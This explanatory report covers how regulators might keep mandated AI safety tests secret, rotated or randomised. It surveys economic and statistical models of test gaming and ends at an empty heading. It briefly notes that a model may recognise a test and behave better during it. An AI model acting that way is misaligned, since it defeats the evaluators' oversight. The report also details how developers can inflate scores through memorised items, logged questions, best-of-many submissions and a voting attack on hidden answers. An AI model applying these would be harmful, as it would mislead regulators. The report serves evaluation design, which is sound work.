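# Hidden, rotating and regulator-held test sets for mandated AI evaluations

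## How a mandated test becomes a training target, and four ways to prevent it

An AI evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a set of questions or tasks, scoring its responses and comparing the total with a standard. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and that companies sell as chatbots or as agents that carry out work on a computer. Developers evaluate their own models, and academics compare models from different companies. Governments now test models too, often through a safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

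A mandated evaluation is one that a law, a regulator or a binding agreement requires. A company that must pass to sell its product has a strong reason to raise its score in the easiest way available, which may leave the model as dangerous as before. In schools, this problem is called teaching to the test, where scores improve without a matching improvement in what the examiner wants to measure. Regulators have four main defences. They can keep the questions secret, replace them regularly, test at unpredictable times, or employ testers who adapt each attempt to the model's earlier responses.

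### What an evaluation consists of

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. The guide divides a test protocol into the choice of items, the format of the prompts, the way testers query the model and the scoring of its outputs. A test item is one question, prompt or task with its scoring rule. A script can score multiple-choice items, but open-ended items need a rubric and a judge, often a second language model.

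Testers also need access to the model. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines. Others keep the weights private, and testers use the model through an API, an interface that lets an outside program exchange text with the developer's computers. Finally, a test needs a threshold, the score that separates a pass from a fail.

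Suppose a country bars the sale of any chatbot that doesn't refuse dangerous chemistry questions. The test has 300 dangerous questions, such as how to make toxic gases, and 300 harmless ones about schoolwork and cleaning products. A model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the dangerous questions (95%) and at most 15 of the harmless ones (5%). Without the harmless questions, a model that refused everything would pass. The percentages come from a real rule, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its suggested training measures include using a bank of safety test questions to optimise the model and then testing it again.

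Before a law sets a pass mark, a score of 94% is information that buyers may weigh or ignore. Once the law requires 95%, that score keeps the product off the market. The developer then gains a great deal from the few extra correct answers needed to pass, and nothing from scoring higher. The law also tends to keep the test from changing, because companies want to know what they must comply with and expect the same treatment as their competitors, so developers can have years to study it.

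### Three routes to an inflated score

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers collect web text in bulk and that text includes published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a case involving ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model (one that the developer has not yet trained to follow instructions). Given a single problem from the public coding test HumanEval, the model solved it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test's order, with the reference solutions and a misspelt word from the original. None of that text was in the input. The unbroken order suggests that the training data included the test file itself, though it does not show whether anyone at the company put it there on purpose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)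 recommends replacing one of the industry's standard coding tests, eighteen months after the test's release, because it had become "increasingly contaminated".

A developer can also deliberately train a model on known test questions. Suppose a model refuses 80% of dangerous chemistry questions, and its developer trains it on some of the 300 test questions until it always refuses those. If *c* is the share of test questions the model has learnt this way and *p* is its refusal rate on all other questions, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. With *p* at 0.8, the score reaches 0.95 when *c* is 0.75, so 225 memorised questions are enough. A model that starts at 90% needs only 150. These figures assume the worst case, in which the training teaches the model nothing about other questions. In that case, the model that started at 80% is certified but still answers one in five of the dangerous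 questions that its customers think up.

Scoring rules can leak as well as questions. In another experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a task asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model named all four ranges that the grading program checked. An outsider can seldom tell from such evidence whether the leak was accidental or deliberate.

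The last way a test can become a training target requires no test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the training text or choosing that text by its effect on test scores. They took 56 base models and found that those from after November 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing. When they gave every model the same extra practice on the kind of task in the test, the lead disappeared. Memorised answers are a poor explanation, because on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models showed no such lead until the researchers recast the same questions as multiple choice. These findings concern knowledge and reasoning in models that are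 now old, so they apply to a refusal test only by analogy.

A developer who has never seen any of the test's 300 dangerous questions may still know that they are short, direct and in English. It can write 50,000 similar questions and train its model to refuse them. This achieves what the regulator wanted if the model also refuses a customer who spreads the request over a long conversation or wraps it in a story. If the model refuses only in the format of the test, its score rises but it remains as dangerous as before. The same training can therefore be honest compliance or teaching to the test, depending on how far the improvement carries over to other formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat the practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

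Secrecy blocks some of these routes much better than others. A hidden test set, also called held-out, private or sequestered, consists of items that the examiner keeps from developers before and after testing. It prevents both accidental contamination and deliberate training on the items, but only while they stay hidden, because nobody can train on text they do not have. It does little to prevent training for the task type if developers know the format. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models trained on a test's "contents or formats" may score too high, but its remedy, keeping questions or answers private, covers only the contents.

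Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, make the same complaint about tests that pair a public set of items with a private one. They would also keep the task types secret, so developers would submit a frozen model before learning whether the exam consists of reasoning problems, text extraction or something else. The organisers would publish everything afterwards. This suits a voluntary research event, but under a law against dangerous chemistry answers, developers would necessarily know the test's subject. The regulator could still withhold the language and length of the questions and how they are disguised.

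### Why AI tests leak more easily than human exams

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, use the SAT, the American college admission test, as their example of a secret test. Its owner keeps active questions confidential, forbids candidates to disclose them and has proctors watch the room. Some questions still leak, but students can remember only so much. Testing an AI model through an API, however, means sending the full text of each question to the developer's servers, where the developer may log it. Running the chemistry test once gives the developer all 600 questions. The regulator keeps the answer key, but that protects very little, because the right response to a question about making a toxic gas is obviously to refuse.

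Developers can promise not to keep logs, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that such promises rest on trust and that test questions could end up in later training even when everyone means well. Testers can avoid the problem by running the model themselves when its weights are public. They mostly cannot do this with the leading proprietary models, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received an unencrypted copy of such a model's weights to keep a test secret. Their remedy is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

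AI tests also lack other safeguards of the exam hall. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking is Broken* that these tests have no proctors, identity checks or appeals, and that teams can submit as often as they like and report their best results. A regulator can fix all of this by rule. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to prevent that way. Students know when they are sitting an exam, but this hardly matters when the exam measures knowledge. A refusal test measures behaviour, so a model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested can pass a test it would otherwise fail. A model may also recognise a test without saying so.

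### The four defences

Under a hidden test set, a public agency writes the 600 chemistry questions and keeps them private, as NIST, the US standards institute, does with the data for one of its voluntary testing programmes. The developer knows the subject, the threshold and probably the format. The agency publishes a pass or a fail, perhaps with a score, but never the questions. This works well against memorisation in the first year, but by the second year the developer's servers have received every question once. Secrecy also puts honest developers at a disadvantage. A developer that keeps its promise not to log the questions, and scores 91%, does not know which 27 dangerous questions its model answered, while a competitor that broke the promise can look them up.

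Hiding the items once is therefore not enough, as Truong and colleagues also conclude. Rotation means retiring used items and replacing them, on a schedule or after exposure. The agency still holds the current questions but may release the old ones. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed fraction every round and never again scoring with a published item. Suppose the chemistry agency replaces 200 of its 600 questions each year and publishes those it retires. A developer whose model failed can then study real examples, but so can anyone who wants to train for the format. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare between versions. If a model's score falls from 96% to 93%, either the model has got worse or the new questions are harder. To separate the two, testers keep some anchor items in both versions, which put the scores on one scale. Developers' servers will already have received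 those items in the earlier test.

In a randomised audit, the auditor chooses the timing, target or content of a check by chance, so that nobody can predict it. The chemistry agency might hold a bank of 10,000 questions, draw 600 on a random day and send them through ordinary customer accounts to the chatbot actually on sale. The developer knows that checks will come, how likely they are and what the penalty is, but not the day, the product or the questions. Afterwards the agency can publish the result and a record of the draw, to show that it did not single anyone out. Such an audit catches a company that submits a cautious model for approval and sells a less cautious one, which neither hidden items nor rotation would do on their own. The developer still receives the questions, but they are harder to pick out among ordinary customers' messages.

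Adaptive red-teaming has no fixed list of items to steal, because evaluators choose each new attempt based on the model's responses so far. For example, a chemist whose direct question is refused might split the request into innocent-looking steps, then pose as a safety inspector, then switch to another language. The testers hold the methods, while the developer knows the scope and perhaps the number of hours in advance. Afterwards the agency publishes a report of what the testers found, probably without the prompts that worked, since those would instruct attackers. Of the four defences, this one does the most to discourage training for a narrow format. It is also hard to fit into law, because a refusal rate of 95% means little when the questions differ from model to model. The threshold would have to take another form, such as no usable recipe within 40 hours of expert effort, and a developer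 that fails can complain that its tester was more skilled than the ones other developers faced.

### What to hide, and what hiding costs

A regulator can publish part of a test and keep the rest secret. Truong and colleagues would keep the test's content private and make its design public. The content is the items, the answers and the scoring thresholds, including the rules that turn single responses into a total. The design is what the test measures, how it does so, and the evidence that it measures this validly. In the chemistry mandate, the agency would keep the 600 questions secret but publish its definition of a dangerous question, how experts wrote the items, and any evidence that models which refuse in the test also refuse real users. The threshold fits this scheme poorly, because a company can hardly obey a legal limit that it is not allowed to know.

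A drawback of this proposal is that the better an agency documents its test design, the more developers learn about the task type. Developers who know the task type can train for it even if the test items stay secret. Truong and colleagues describe a similar problem with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users supply constantly changing prompts and vote on the answers. Its prompts are hard to memorise, but its scoring formula is fixed and public, so companies can optimise for the formula instead.

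An agency that withholds any part of a test creates four problems. Secrecy reduces transparency, because the public must take the agency's word for what a pass means. It hurts reproducibility, because outside researchers cannot rerun the test without its items. It weakens contestability, because a developer has a harder time learning why its model failed and challenging the result. It may also prevent recognition abroad, because a foreign regulator that cannot inspect the questions has little reason to accept the result and may require its own test.

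## Economic models: when hiding the test changes behaviour

An agency has good reason to accept these drawbacks only if secrecy changes how developers train their AI models. Economists have modelled the same problem with speeding drivers, students and banks, and their results suggest that an examiner should sometimes reveal the questions, contrary to the common view. In these economic models, secrecy can make people comply everywhere or nowhere, depending on how burdensome it is to comply, the number of checks and the size of the penalty. These results follow from assumptions, and only field studies of secret and random checks can show whether people behave this way.

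### Police on the road

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, working paper 2004, journal article 2006) describes a city with too few police to watch all its roads. The city has *Z* miles of road and *G* officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of *K* if an officer is there.

Suppose the city places its officers at random and keeps their positions secret. Each mile then has an officer with probability *G*/*Z*, so the expected fine for speeding on it is *GK*/*Z*. Drivers speed on every mile if *V* is larger than this and obey on every mile if *V* is smaller. If the city announces the positions instead, drivers obey on the *G* watched miles, as long as *K* is larger than *V*, and speed on the rest. Announcing is therefore better when *GK*/*Z* < *V* < *K*, because it makes *G* miles safe and secrecy makes none safe.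 When *GK*/*Z* is larger than *V*, secrecy is better, because it makes all *Z* miles safe.

An AI mandate might list 100 categories of hazard, such as toxic gases, explosives and malware. Suppose the agency can test only ten of them and fines the developer $20 million for each one the model fails. If the agency keeps its choice secret, each category has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, so neglecting one costs the developer $2 million on average. If making a category safe costs $1 million, the developer does so for all 100, while it would neglect 90 of them if the agency announced the ten. If making a category safe costs $3 million, the developer would rather pay expected fines of $200 million than spend $300 million on safety, so secrecy achieves nothing, whereas announcing the ten categories would make those ten safe.

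Lazear uses this result to explain why young children are told in advance which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the subject of their exam. Learning is hard for the children, so a vague threat of a test would not get them to study. By the same logic, secrecy should work best on developers that can make their models safe easily, perhaps because they have experienced safety teams. Developers that find safety hard may respond only if they know exactly what will be tested.

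### Announcing part of the test

An agency can also announce a pool of categories and draw the ten it tests from that pool. If the pool has *N* categories, each has a 10/*N* chance of being tested, and neglecting it costs the developer 200/*N* on average. When making a category safe costs 3, the developer covers the whole pool as long as 200/*N* is at least 3, which allows a pool of up to 66. Under full secrecy the developer would cover none, and under full disclosure only ten. The largest pool the developer will fully cover is *GK*/*V*. Lazear mentions a real case from July 2004, when the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80.

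| Cost of making one category safe | Safe categories under full secrecy | Safe categories if the agency announces the ten | Safe categories with the best pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 66 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 34 categories outside the pool get no protection. The example treats all hazards as equally harmful, but a real agency would put the worst ones in the pool, just as Lazear would send police to the roads where accidents do the most damage.

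The best pool size is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated cost. If the true cost is 3.1 rather than 3, a developer facing a pool of 66 neglects all of them, because neglect costs only 3.03 on average. A pool of 50 would still work at any cost up to 4. Agencies seldom know developers' costs precisely, so they should choose a smaller pool than the formula allows.

Lazear deals with this uncertainty by letting costs vary across people and items. In a numerical example, there are 100 things to learn, ten exam questions and a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer, and the cost *V* of learning an item ranges from 0 to 1. If most costs are near 1 (with density 2*V*), the average student learns 2.5 items when the teacher announces the questions and only 0.25 when they are secret. If most costs are near 0 (with density 2 − 2*V*), the average student learns 7.5 items when the questions are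 announced and 9.75 when they are secret. A partial pool can be best when costs cluster in the middle of the range.

The economic model assumes that learning one item does not make any other item easier to learn. This may not hold for safety training, since an AI model that learns to refuse questions about one toxic gas will probably refuse questions about others. Announcing the list of tested categories would then improve safety in some unlisted categories too.

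Lazear also considers only incentives, not what the tester learns. Where safety costs 3 per category, a secret test of ten random categories finds ten failures, which are a fair sample of the whole model. An announced test finds ten passes, and the agency learns nothing about the other 90 categories. An agency with the power to block the model may therefore prefer a secret test even when it deters nobody. Lazear's version for tax audits includes a worse reason to prefer secrecy. When there are few auditors, secret audits bring in more money than announced ones because everyone cheats and some pay fines. In the example above, an AI agency that kept its fines would collect 200 from the secret test and nothing from the announced one.

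### How often to audit and how much to fine

The same inequality applies to randomised audits. If *p* is the chance that a check falls on a given violation, the audit deters that violation when *pK* is at least *V*. For a given penalty, the audit rate must be at least *V*/*K*; for a given audit rate, the penalty must be at least *V*/*p*. With a compliance cost of 3 and a penalty of 20, the agency must check 15% of categories. If it can check only 10%, it must raise the penalty to 30. Checking more than *V*/*K* adds no deterrence in this model.

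This assumes that a check always finds the problem. If it finds the problem only with probability *d*, the condition becomes *pdK* ≥ *V*. A test that misses half of all unsafe categories needs an audit rate of 30% with a penalty of 20, or 10% with a penalty of 60. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them lowers *d*.

Some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent, so deterring every violation can produce too much compliance. To make people weigh the harm correctly, Lazear sets the penalty at the social value of compliance divided by the chance of a check. If neglecting a category does harm worth 50 and the audit rate is 10%, the penalty should be 500.

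AI penalties may be much weaker than these. Deterrence depends on the developer's actual loss, not the maximum fine in the statute. If a company can retrain a failed model and resubmit it a month later, it may lose only a month of sales. If the loss is 4 and the compliance cost is 3, the agency would have to check 75% of categories. If the loss is smaller than the compliance cost, no audit rate is high enough.

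Fines in Lazear's model also add up across failures, while a ban is imposed only once. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which can make each of 100 categories safe at a cost of 1, loses 20 whether it fails one category or all of them. Neglecting all 100 saves it 100 and costs it 20, so it does nothing. The ban would have to cost it more than 100 to change that decision. Testing more categories would not help, because a single test already catches a developer that has neglected everything.

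Raising the penalty also has a drawback because, as Lazear notes, people try harder to find out what an examiner will check when the stakes rise. Suppose the penalty is 40 and safety costs 3 per category. If the test categories are secret, the developer spends 300 to cover all 100. If it learns which ten the agency will test, it needs to spend only 30, so the leaked list is worth 270 to it.

### Hidden weights

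In Lazear's model, secrecy matters because the examiner cannot test everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) show in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that secrecy can help even when the examiner measures everything. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would choose.

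In the model, an employer wants a worker to balance effort between two tasks, as an agency might want from a chatbot developer. The tasks could be making the chatbot refuse short, direct requests for dangerous chemistry and making it refuse the same requests spread over a long conversation. The developer knows which task is easier for it, but the agency does not. If the agency publishes the weight of each task in the final score, some developers will put all their effort into the easier one. Offering a choice of published weightings does not solve this, because developers pick the one that rewards what they find easy.

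The agency can instead toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task gets the larger weight. A developer that has worked on only one task then faces a gamble, so a risk-averse developer will work on both. The gap between its efforts on the cheaper and the costlier task is ln[(*λ* − *k*)/(1 − *kλ*)] divided by *rβ*(1 − *k*), where *λ* is the cost of the costlier task relative to the cheaper one, *r* is the developer's risk aversion, *β* is the larger weight, and *k* is the smaller weight as a fraction of the larger.

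Suppose one task costs 25% more than the other, *β* is 1 and the smaller weight is zero. When *r* is 4, the developer puts about 1.3 times as much effort into the cheaper task as into the more expensive one. The ratio rises to 3.3 when *r* is 1, and the developer abandons the more expensive task once *r* falls to about 0.5. A developer that does not mind risk therefore games the hidden weights just as it would game published ones.

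It is hard to say whether AI companies are averse to risk. A company with many products and diversified investors may care only about the average result, while a company whose survival depends on one release may fear failure much more. Venture investors may even welcome a gamble. Lazear's condition is more robust here because it holds for people who care only about the average result. If they were averse to risk, secrecy would deter them at a lower audit rate.

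Published weights are also better if the agency cares little about balance, or if it knows which task is harder and can reward that task more. Ederer and colleagues consider only rewards that are a simple weighted sum of the two results, and they concede that a transparent scheme would do better if it could be as complicated as the employer liked. A safety law can use a simple transparent scheme, because it can require a pass on both tasks, and a developer then gains nothing by neglecting one. Hidden weights are therefore more useful for a graded score or a public ranking than for a licence.

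### Random scoring

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name strategic classification, in which people can pay to change the inputs to a scoring rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example in which half the candidates deserve to pass and score 2, while the rest score 1. An undeserving candidate can fake a 2 by paying half of what passing is worth. If everyone with a 2 passes, all the undeserving candidates pay to fake it, and the examiner is right about only half the candidates. The examiner would do no better by passing everyone or failing everyone.

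If the examiner instead passes every 2 and tosses a coin for every 1, faking a 2 raises a candidate's chance of passing from one half to certainty. That gain only equals the effort of faking, so candidates have no reason to do it. The examiner is right about all the deserving candidates and half of the others, or 75% overall. Braverman and Garg prove a more general result about accuracy minus the effort that deserving candidates waste on raising their scores. Under simple assumptions about how much effort this takes, there is always a rule that maximises this measure and under which nobody changes their score.

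For dangerous models, this remedy looks worse than the problem it is meant to solve. The agency would have to license half of the models it can see are unsafe, and the 75% figure gives this mistake no more weight than rejecting a safe model. The agency would also make different decisions for developers with identical results, which the law may forbid.

The coin toss also works only if the examiner cannot back out of it. Once every candidate shows an honest score, the examiner can do better by failing everyone who scores 1, and candidates who expect this will start faking again. An agency could bind itself with a statute and a public draw. Ederer and colleagues' scheme requires less commitment, because hidden weights still balance effort if the employer chooses between them after seeing the results.

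Braverman and Garg suggest giving the examiner a noisier measurement, which is a more practical kind of randomness. Truong and colleagues point out that a hidden, changing test set already does this, since the same model can get different scores on different days. Suppose an agency draws 300 dangerous questions from a large bank and requires 285 refusals. A model that refuses 94% of the bank passes about 28% of the time, and one that refuses 96% passes about 85% of the time. The chance of passing rises gradually around the threshold, so a small cosmetic improvement is worth less than under a sharp cutoff.

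These results assume that faking changes only the score. If training for the test also makes the model safer, a rule that discourages such training does harm. The results therefore apply only to training that raises the score without improving safety, which an agency often cannot distinguish from honest compliance.

Developers can gradually work out a fixed hidden test, unlike a random one. Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as a practical solution because some information will leak over time. Truong and colleagues cite two further problems. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a rule can make it less accurate when the examiner does not know what candidates believe about it. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) showed that candidates who pool their results can infer a hidden rule, and that some groups can do this better than others. Large developers that have submitted dozens of models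 would probably know more about a fixed hidden test than a newcomer.

### Developers that become too cautious

Secrecy can also deter useful products. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) studies this in the tests regulators use to estimate whether a bank would survive a crisis. In the model, the bank knows how a risky investment would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank always wants to invest, but society benefits only if the investment is sound enough. The bank passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails the test, it must give up the investment and also bear a cost.

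If a regulator reveals a high estimate in advance, the bank knows it will pass, so it invests even if it knows that the estimate has missed a serious danger. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank invests only if its chance of passing is at least *c*/(*c* + *u*), where *u* is what it would gain by passing and *c* is what it would lose by failing.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot to help students with chemistry. It would earn 5 if the chatbot passed a secret safety test and lose 20 if it failed, so it needs at least an 80% chance of passing to break even. If the company knows the chatbot is safe but puts its chance of passing at 70%, it will cancel the launch or train the chatbot to refuse more questions, including harmless ones. Putting harmless questions in the test limits these extra refusals, but only for the kinds of question the test includes. American banks described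 a similar problem when they said they could fail under the Federal Reserve's secret models despite their best efforts.

The regulator can correct this overcaution by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. But when banks that face the same pass mark differ enough, full disclosure is better than full secrecy. In the chatbot example, a reckless competitor that would lose only 1 by failing needs just a 17% chance of passing to go ahead, so a test easy enough to reassure the careful company may also lead the competitor to launch something dangerous. Full disclosure may well be better under AI laws too, because they tend to set one threshold for companies that range from start-ups to some of the largest in the world.

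The regulator may do better still by revealing only whether its estimate is above some cutoff. A bank then learns when its investment looks doubtful and doesn't make it. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary of the two economists' work for general readers, recommends an easy test and complete secrecy if failure hurts the bank a lot, and a hard test with partial disclosure if it hurts little. The final journal version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), keeps the conclusion that some disclosure can help when banks have a strong appetite for risk. On this reasoning, an AI agency with weak penalties should disclose something. Like Braverman and Garg's coin toss, the policy works only if the regulator commits to it in advance.

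Partial disclosure is also risky. According to the Duke summary, if a regulator shows how its model treats a few example portfolios, too many banks may copy them and then suffer in the same crisis. Similarly, if sample questions from an AI test were released, developers could all train on them and leave the same gaps.

### Publishing the procedure but not the items

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model AI tests directly and distinguish two kinds of openness. Item-level transparency means publishing the questions currently in use. Procedural transparency means publishing who runs the test, how they choose its expert writers, how they check for contamination and when they retire old questions. The distinction resembles Truong and colleagues' division between content and design, but procedural transparency also covers how the testing institution is run.

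The model describes how the validity of a test, *B*, changes over time, where validity is how precisely the test's scores track the real quality of AI models. Each period the test loses a share *δ* of its validity, as models improve and questions leak, and gains an amount *A* from new questions, so next period's validity is (1 − *δ*)*B* + *A*. Publishing live questions raises *δ*, because developers can train on them, while publishing the procedure raises *A*, because it makes the institution more accountable and so leads to better renewal of the test.

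Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each of these effects without measuring any of them. Their only data are the earnings of more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts for AI training and evaluation. The earnings data support their claim that people who can write very hard questions are scarce, but have no bearing on transparency.

The most doubtful assumption is that publishing the procedure never helps developers game the test, since it may reveal the task type. Suppose a test loses 15% of its validity each year and regains 12 points, so that it settles at a validity of 80. If publishing the procedure raises the yearly gain to 15 points but also raises the loss to 20%, the test settles at 75. If the loss rises only to 17%, the same gain brings the test to about 88, and publishing improves it. The case for publishing therefore depends on how quickly a hidden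 test loses validity, which the model does not specify.

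## Statistics and simulations: how fast a hidden test set wears out and what rotation costs

A hidden test can wear out even if nobody leaks a question, because developers learn something from every score. How fast this happens depends on the number of items, the number of attempts and how much detail the agency reveals each time. Statisticians have worked out how bad the damage can get and how to limit it, but their results assume that developers see only their scores. A developer that has logged the questions doesn't need to infer anything from scores. The only remedy then is to write new questions, which is expensive and makes results hard to compare from year to year.

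### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 items, and a model would get 80% of all such questions right. Its score on these particular 1,000 varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors, or 2.5 points, too high. The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted that many private versions from Meta on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of another model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the difference.

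The expected gain is 2.5 points if the errors in the 27 scores are independent. That assumption is too pessimistic for a fixed test, because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the expected gain halves to about 1.3 points. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found such strong correlations among the top 50 entries in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

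Even a small advantage matters when a law sets a pass mark. The chemistry model that refuses 94% of the question bank passes about 28% of the time. If the agency draws new questions for every attempt, the model's chance of passing at least once is 63% in three attempts and 81% in five. Fresh questions prevent memorisation, but each draw gives a weak model another chance to pass by luck.

### Learning from each score

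A developer can do more damage by using each score to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test with secret yes/no answers. With 1,000 questions, the attacker might submit 200 sets of random answers, about half of which will score above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and answers each question by their majority vote. Each kept set is slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up their small advantages, so the combined answers score about 60%. With 1,000 random sets, they would score about 71%. The attacker would still get only half right on any other questions.

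Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of items. Slight rounding does not prevent it. On a test with 1,000 items, the attack still works when the agency rounds scores to the nearest three points.

A developer already knows the right answers in a refusal test, but it could do something similar through training. It could make many small random changes to a model, keep those that raised the score on the hidden test and combine them. Some of these changes would make the model safer, while others would only improve its answers to the hidden questions.

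Ordinary data analysis can produce the same error without intent to cheat. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, with random labels that no program could predict more than half the time. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, built a classifier from 500 of them and tested it on the same hidden examples. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%. According to *The Generic Holdout*, an analyst can use a set of *n* items to answer a number of questions exponential in *n* if they are all chosen in advance, but only a number proportional to *n* if each question depends on earlier answers.

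Real developers seem to do much less damage than this. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which researchers used fresh test data from the organisers and found little sign of overfitting. One possible reason is that many of these tests have numerous possible answers to each question. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that this makes a test harder to exploit. A test that scores each response as either a refusal or an answer lacks that protection.

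In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly by training 36,000 small models. They tried random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, 30 at a time, and picked the best of each 30 using either separate validation data or the test itself. Using the test raised scores by about 0.1 points on a set of images and by up to 2.8 points on a small language test. When every model had this advantage, the top-ranked model stayed the same on each of the five tests.

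These findings are less reassuring for a law with a fixed pass mark than for a ranking. If every model's score rises by a point, the ranking stays the same, but more models pass. The ranking does change if only some developers tune on the test. When Fregonara and colleagues gave one model this advantage and not its rivals, 18 of 40 models moved up the ranking. They also acknowledge that random search is a weak way to exploit a test, because it ignores earlier scores when choosing what to try next.

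### Two ways to reveal less

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, needs two sets of items from the same source. An AI agency could write 2,000 questions, publish a random half for practice and hide the rest. When a developer submits a model, the agency's program scores it on both halves. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, say four points plus or minus some random noise, the program returns the practice score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added. A developer whose model does equally well on both halves therefore learns almost nothing about the hidden questions, while one whose model has memorised the practice questions learns only roughly how much worse it does on the hidden ones.

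The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member (here, a test item). If the hidden set is large enough, every answer is very likely to stay within a chosen error of the truth. The guarantee lasts until submissions reach either of two limits. The limit on total submissions is exponential in the number of hidden items, and the limit on submissions with a large difference between the two scores is roughly the square of that number.

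In the experiment with random labels, this procedure prevented the false 63%. But with a threshold of four points, the reported accuracy can be up to four points off. Under a 95% pass mark, a model that scores 95% on the practice questions and 91% on the hidden questions could pass. An agency could use a smaller threshold, but would then need more questions.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, needs no practice set. The agency stores the developer's best score so far and compares each new version with it. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, the agency rounds it to the nearest step, announces it and stores it. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. For example, if the stored score is 80% and the step is one point, versions that score 79.2%, 80.4% and 80.9% all get "80%", while one that scores 81.3% gets "81%". From there, the developer can see at most 20 improvements from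 the original 80%, however many versions it submits, so it cannot collect the many small, lucky gains that the voting attack needs.

The Ladder's largest possible error grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises it by about a quarter, compared with a tenfold increase for an ordinary leaderboard. But this guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the formula gives an error of about 17 points even if its unknown constant is only one.

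The Ladder did much better than this when Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack on 4,000 labels. Its score stayed within the range expected from chance, while the ordinary leaderboard's score became badly inflated. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest through the Ladder and got almost the same ranking, so honest competitors would have lost little.

Developers can defeat the method by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A regulator would have to count a company, its subsidiaries and anyone else who submits on its behalf as a single developer.

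### Rules a regulator could adopt

A simpler rule is to announce only a pass or a fail and to limit the number of attempts. Blum and Hardt prove their guarantee by counting the sequences of feedback that a developer could receive, and pass/fail results allow very few. A developer that reaches its fifth attempt has failed four times, so it could have planned all five submissions before the first. Its advantage is then no greater than if it had picked the best of five. For a true score of 80% on the 1,000-item test, this is about 1.5 points if the errors are independent.

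The agency can offset this by raising the pass mark. Suppose it wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a model whose true refusal rate is 95%. With 1,000 questions and one attempt, the pass mark should be about 96.1%. With five attempts, it should be about 96.6%. The limit on attempts must cover all of a developer's attempts on the same hidden set, or the developer could start again by renaming its model.

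Pass/fail results don't tell developers what went wrong, which makes problems harder to fix. An agency could name the broad area of failure, such as requests spread over several messages, and count each such answer against the developer's allowance. Coarse scores are a compromise, but the steps must be much wider than the chance variation in the score, or the voting attack still works.

### Rotation and comparable scores

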